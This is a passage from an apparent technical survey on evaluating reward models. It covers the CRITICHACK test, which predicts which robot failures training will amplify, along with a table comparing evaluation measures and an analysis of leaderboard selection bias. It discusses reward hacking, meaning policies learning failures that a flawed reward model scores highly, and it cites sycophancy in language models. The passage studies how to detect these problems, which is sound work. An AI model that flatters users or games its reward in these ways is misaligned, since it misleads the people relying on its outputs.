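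Another approach is to examine the reward model's internal representations. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) introduces a benchmark of six tasks, each testing whether these representations capture a particular dimension of preference. It reports that the results correlate strongly with how well language models trained with the reward models perform, and that reward models often do poorly at capturing several dimensions at once. Such tests could help a developer find what a reward model is missing. But a reward model can represent a quality internally and still give it too little weight in the score, and optimisation acts only on the score.

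### Predicting which failures will grow

All of these tests produce an overall score, but a developer may care more about which particular failures training will make common. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, developed a test for such failures in robot reward models, which score attempts at a task from camera images.

In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. After training against a reward model called Robometer, successes rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the robot was instead trained on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which was within the margin of error. A developer who watched only the success rate would have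 thought Robometer was working well.

Accuracy would have been reassuring too, since Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot achieved very little, which makes them easy to recognise. Robometer scored a random success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The overall figure was high despite this weakness because wrong-drawer attempts made up only about a sixth of the failures.

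The test relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β, which multiplies the probability of each attempt by e^(score/β) and then rescales. When β is large, optimisation is weak and e^(score/β) is close to 1 + score/β. Averaging this over a type of outcome, and dividing by the average over all attempts, gives

new share ≈ old share × (1 + (average score of that outcome − overall average score)/β).

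An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average, even if successes score higher. Robometer's average score was 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. With β = 2, the formula raises the share of successes from 17.2% to 20.0% and that of wrong-drawer failures from 14.1% to 16.1%, while attempts that achieved little become less common.

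To use the test, a developer runs the policy before any training, labels each attempt by outcome, scores the attempts with the reward model and compares the average scores for each outcome. Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. The test flagged a problem in five of their nine studies, and in all nine the results of training matched the test's prediction. They made seven of the predictions before training. In the most striking case, a robot had to stack a particular cube, and stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in the one arrangement the test flagged and disappeared in two others.

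They also compared the test with accuracy in a simplified setting where training could only choose among 24 fixed sources of randomness for the robot's movements. Across the drawer experiments with Robometer, the change in wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between the wrong-drawer average and the overall average, but only 0.10 with how well Robometer distinguished successes from wrong-drawer failures before training.

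The test works only if someone has thought of the failure in advance, because an outcome that nobody has labelled has no average to compare. The developer also has to decide which attempts the failure would replace. For the drawers this was all attempts, but for the cubes it was only the correct stacks, since the robot chose a cube by its position and incorrect stacks replaced correct ones. Averages are also a guide only to weak optimisation. Under strong optimisation the highest scores matter most, so a failure that usually scores badly but occasionally scores extremely well could pass the test and still dominate.

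The formula is not specific to robots. Luo and colleagues cite work by Shapira and others that found the same condition for sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. A developer could sample answers from a chatbot, mark those that flatter the user or turn everything into a list, and check whether the reward model scores them above average. This would require few resources, but all nine successful predictions are about robots on two tasks, and language models can fail in many more ways.

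### What each measure needs and misses

| Measure | What it needs | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Labelled pairs | How often the reward model orders typical answers correctly | The size of errors, and rare high scores |
| One right answer in four (*RewardBench 2*) | Prompts with one right and three wrong answers | Choice among a few answers, and noise between equally good ones | Whether the reward model suits the policy |
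| Harm-aware accuracy (Shang and colleagues) | Labelled pairs and samples from the policy | Mistakes that are likely to affect training | Most of the variation in outcomes |
| Selection curve (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*) | Many checkable answers per prompt | Quality of the top-scoring answer, and early overoptimisation | Rare errors, and tasks without checkable answers |
| Degree of overoptimisation (Kim and colleagues) | Optimised policies and a measure of true quality | Damage done by optimisation | Some aspects of downstream performance |
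| Internal probes (*Probing Preference Representations*) | Access to the reward model's internals | Which dimensions of preference it represents | How errors in the final score affect selection |
| Average score by outcome (Luo and colleagues) | Labelled samples from the untrained policy | Which known failures training will make more common | Failures nobody has named, and strong optimisation |
| Full training run | Optimisation and fresh judgements for each candidate | The actual outcome | Other policies and training settings |

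For best-of-n, a selection test with as many answers as the developer's compute allows seems the natural choice, since it measures nearly the same thing as the final use. For reinforcement learning, no measure that takes little compute is reliable enough to replace a training run, so it makes more sense to use such measures to discard bad candidates, check the rest for known failures, and train against two or three that match the policy.

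### The best score on a leaderboard

Whichever measure a developer uses, picking the reward model with the highest score is also subject to the regressional effect. Here the developer is choosing among reward models instead of answers, and the benchmark score is the noisy proxy.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,865 items and a reward model would get 75% right if it could take an endless supply of similar items. Its score on the actual items varies by chance, with a standard error of

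√(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,865) = 0.010,

or one percentage point. If 100 reward models are all exactly this good, the highest of their scores will on average be 2.5 standard errors too high, as in the optimizer's curse. The winner would appear to be about 77.5% accurate, and its lead over the average would be entirely luck.

For RewardBench 2 the standard error is a little larger, because the final score is an unweighted average of the six domains. The 102 Ties items count as much as the 495 Focus items, so luck on a small domain affects the final score more. If every domain behaved like a test with 75% accuracy, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, and the best of 100 equally good models would score about 3 points above its true level.

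These figures assume that the reward models' sampling errors are independent. In practice, all the models are scored on the same test, and many share a base model or training data, so they tend to succeed and fail on the same items. Shared luck doesn't change which model scores highest. If the correlation between any two models' sampling errors is ρ, the winner's expected excess falls from 2.5 points to 2.5 × √(1 − ρ), which is 1.8 points for ρ = 0.5 and 0.8 for ρ = 0.9. The calculation also assumes that the test items are independent, and near-duplicate prompts would make the standard error larger.

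Real reward models differ in true accuracy, which makes selection bias less serious at the top of a varied leaderboard. If the standard deviation were 3 points for true accuracy and 1 point for noise, the shrinkage factor would be 0.9. The best of 100 models would then score about 7.9 points above average, with only 0.8 points of that due to luck. Selection bias matters most when the candidates are close together. In the results published with RewardBench 2, the reward models in eighth to fifteenth place are all within 1.4 points of each other, so their order could easily change with a new set of prompts.

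A score on a leaderboard can itself be the best of multiple attempts, which is easy to overlook. RewardBench 2 tested chatbots as judges with two prompting methods and reported the better result for each chatbot. When it compared base models and training data, it showed the best reward model from several training settings and random seeds. Both choices are reasonable for finding out what a model can do, but they raise the reported scores slightly, and by more for models with more attempts.

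As with a selected answer, the remedy is to measure the winning reward model again, here on new items from the same source. *RewardBench 2* takes only about eight minutes to run on an 8-billion-parameter reward model, so most of the work is in writing and checking the new items. A developer who can't do that work could set aside half the existing items at the start, choose a model using the other half, and report its score on the half set aside, although the standard error on each half would be about 1.4 points instead of 1. Human votes are easier to renew, and *Preference Proxy Evaluations* points out that a new set can be collected from its public voting site at any time.

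The second score is unbiased only if it belongs to the model that won on the first. If a developer rescored the top ten models and reported the highest new score, that score would again be biased upward. With ten equally good models, independent errors and a standard error of one point, it would be about 1.5 points too high on average.

Fresh items also don't narrow the gap between the benchmark and the outcome it is supposed to predict. If benchmark scores and outcomes are jointly normal with correlation r, the top scorer out of 100 will on average have an outcome 2.5 × r standard deviations above the mean. That is 2.2 standard deviations at the correlation of 0.87 found with best-of-16, but only 1.0 at a correlation of 0.4. Competition for leaderboard places can weaken the correlation further. RewardBench 2 reports that scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less closely for other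 people's reward models than for the paper's own, and suggests that some teams may have tuned their models to the old benchmark. Such tuning would be an example of Goodhart's law in its original sense, and a larger test set wouldn't prevent it.

The reward model that scored highest of the 17 in the PPO experiment, at 72.9, would probably have done well on fresh benchmark items too. Luck may have raised its score slightly, but the main problem was that it didn't suit the policy, and the developers discovered this only by training the policy against it.
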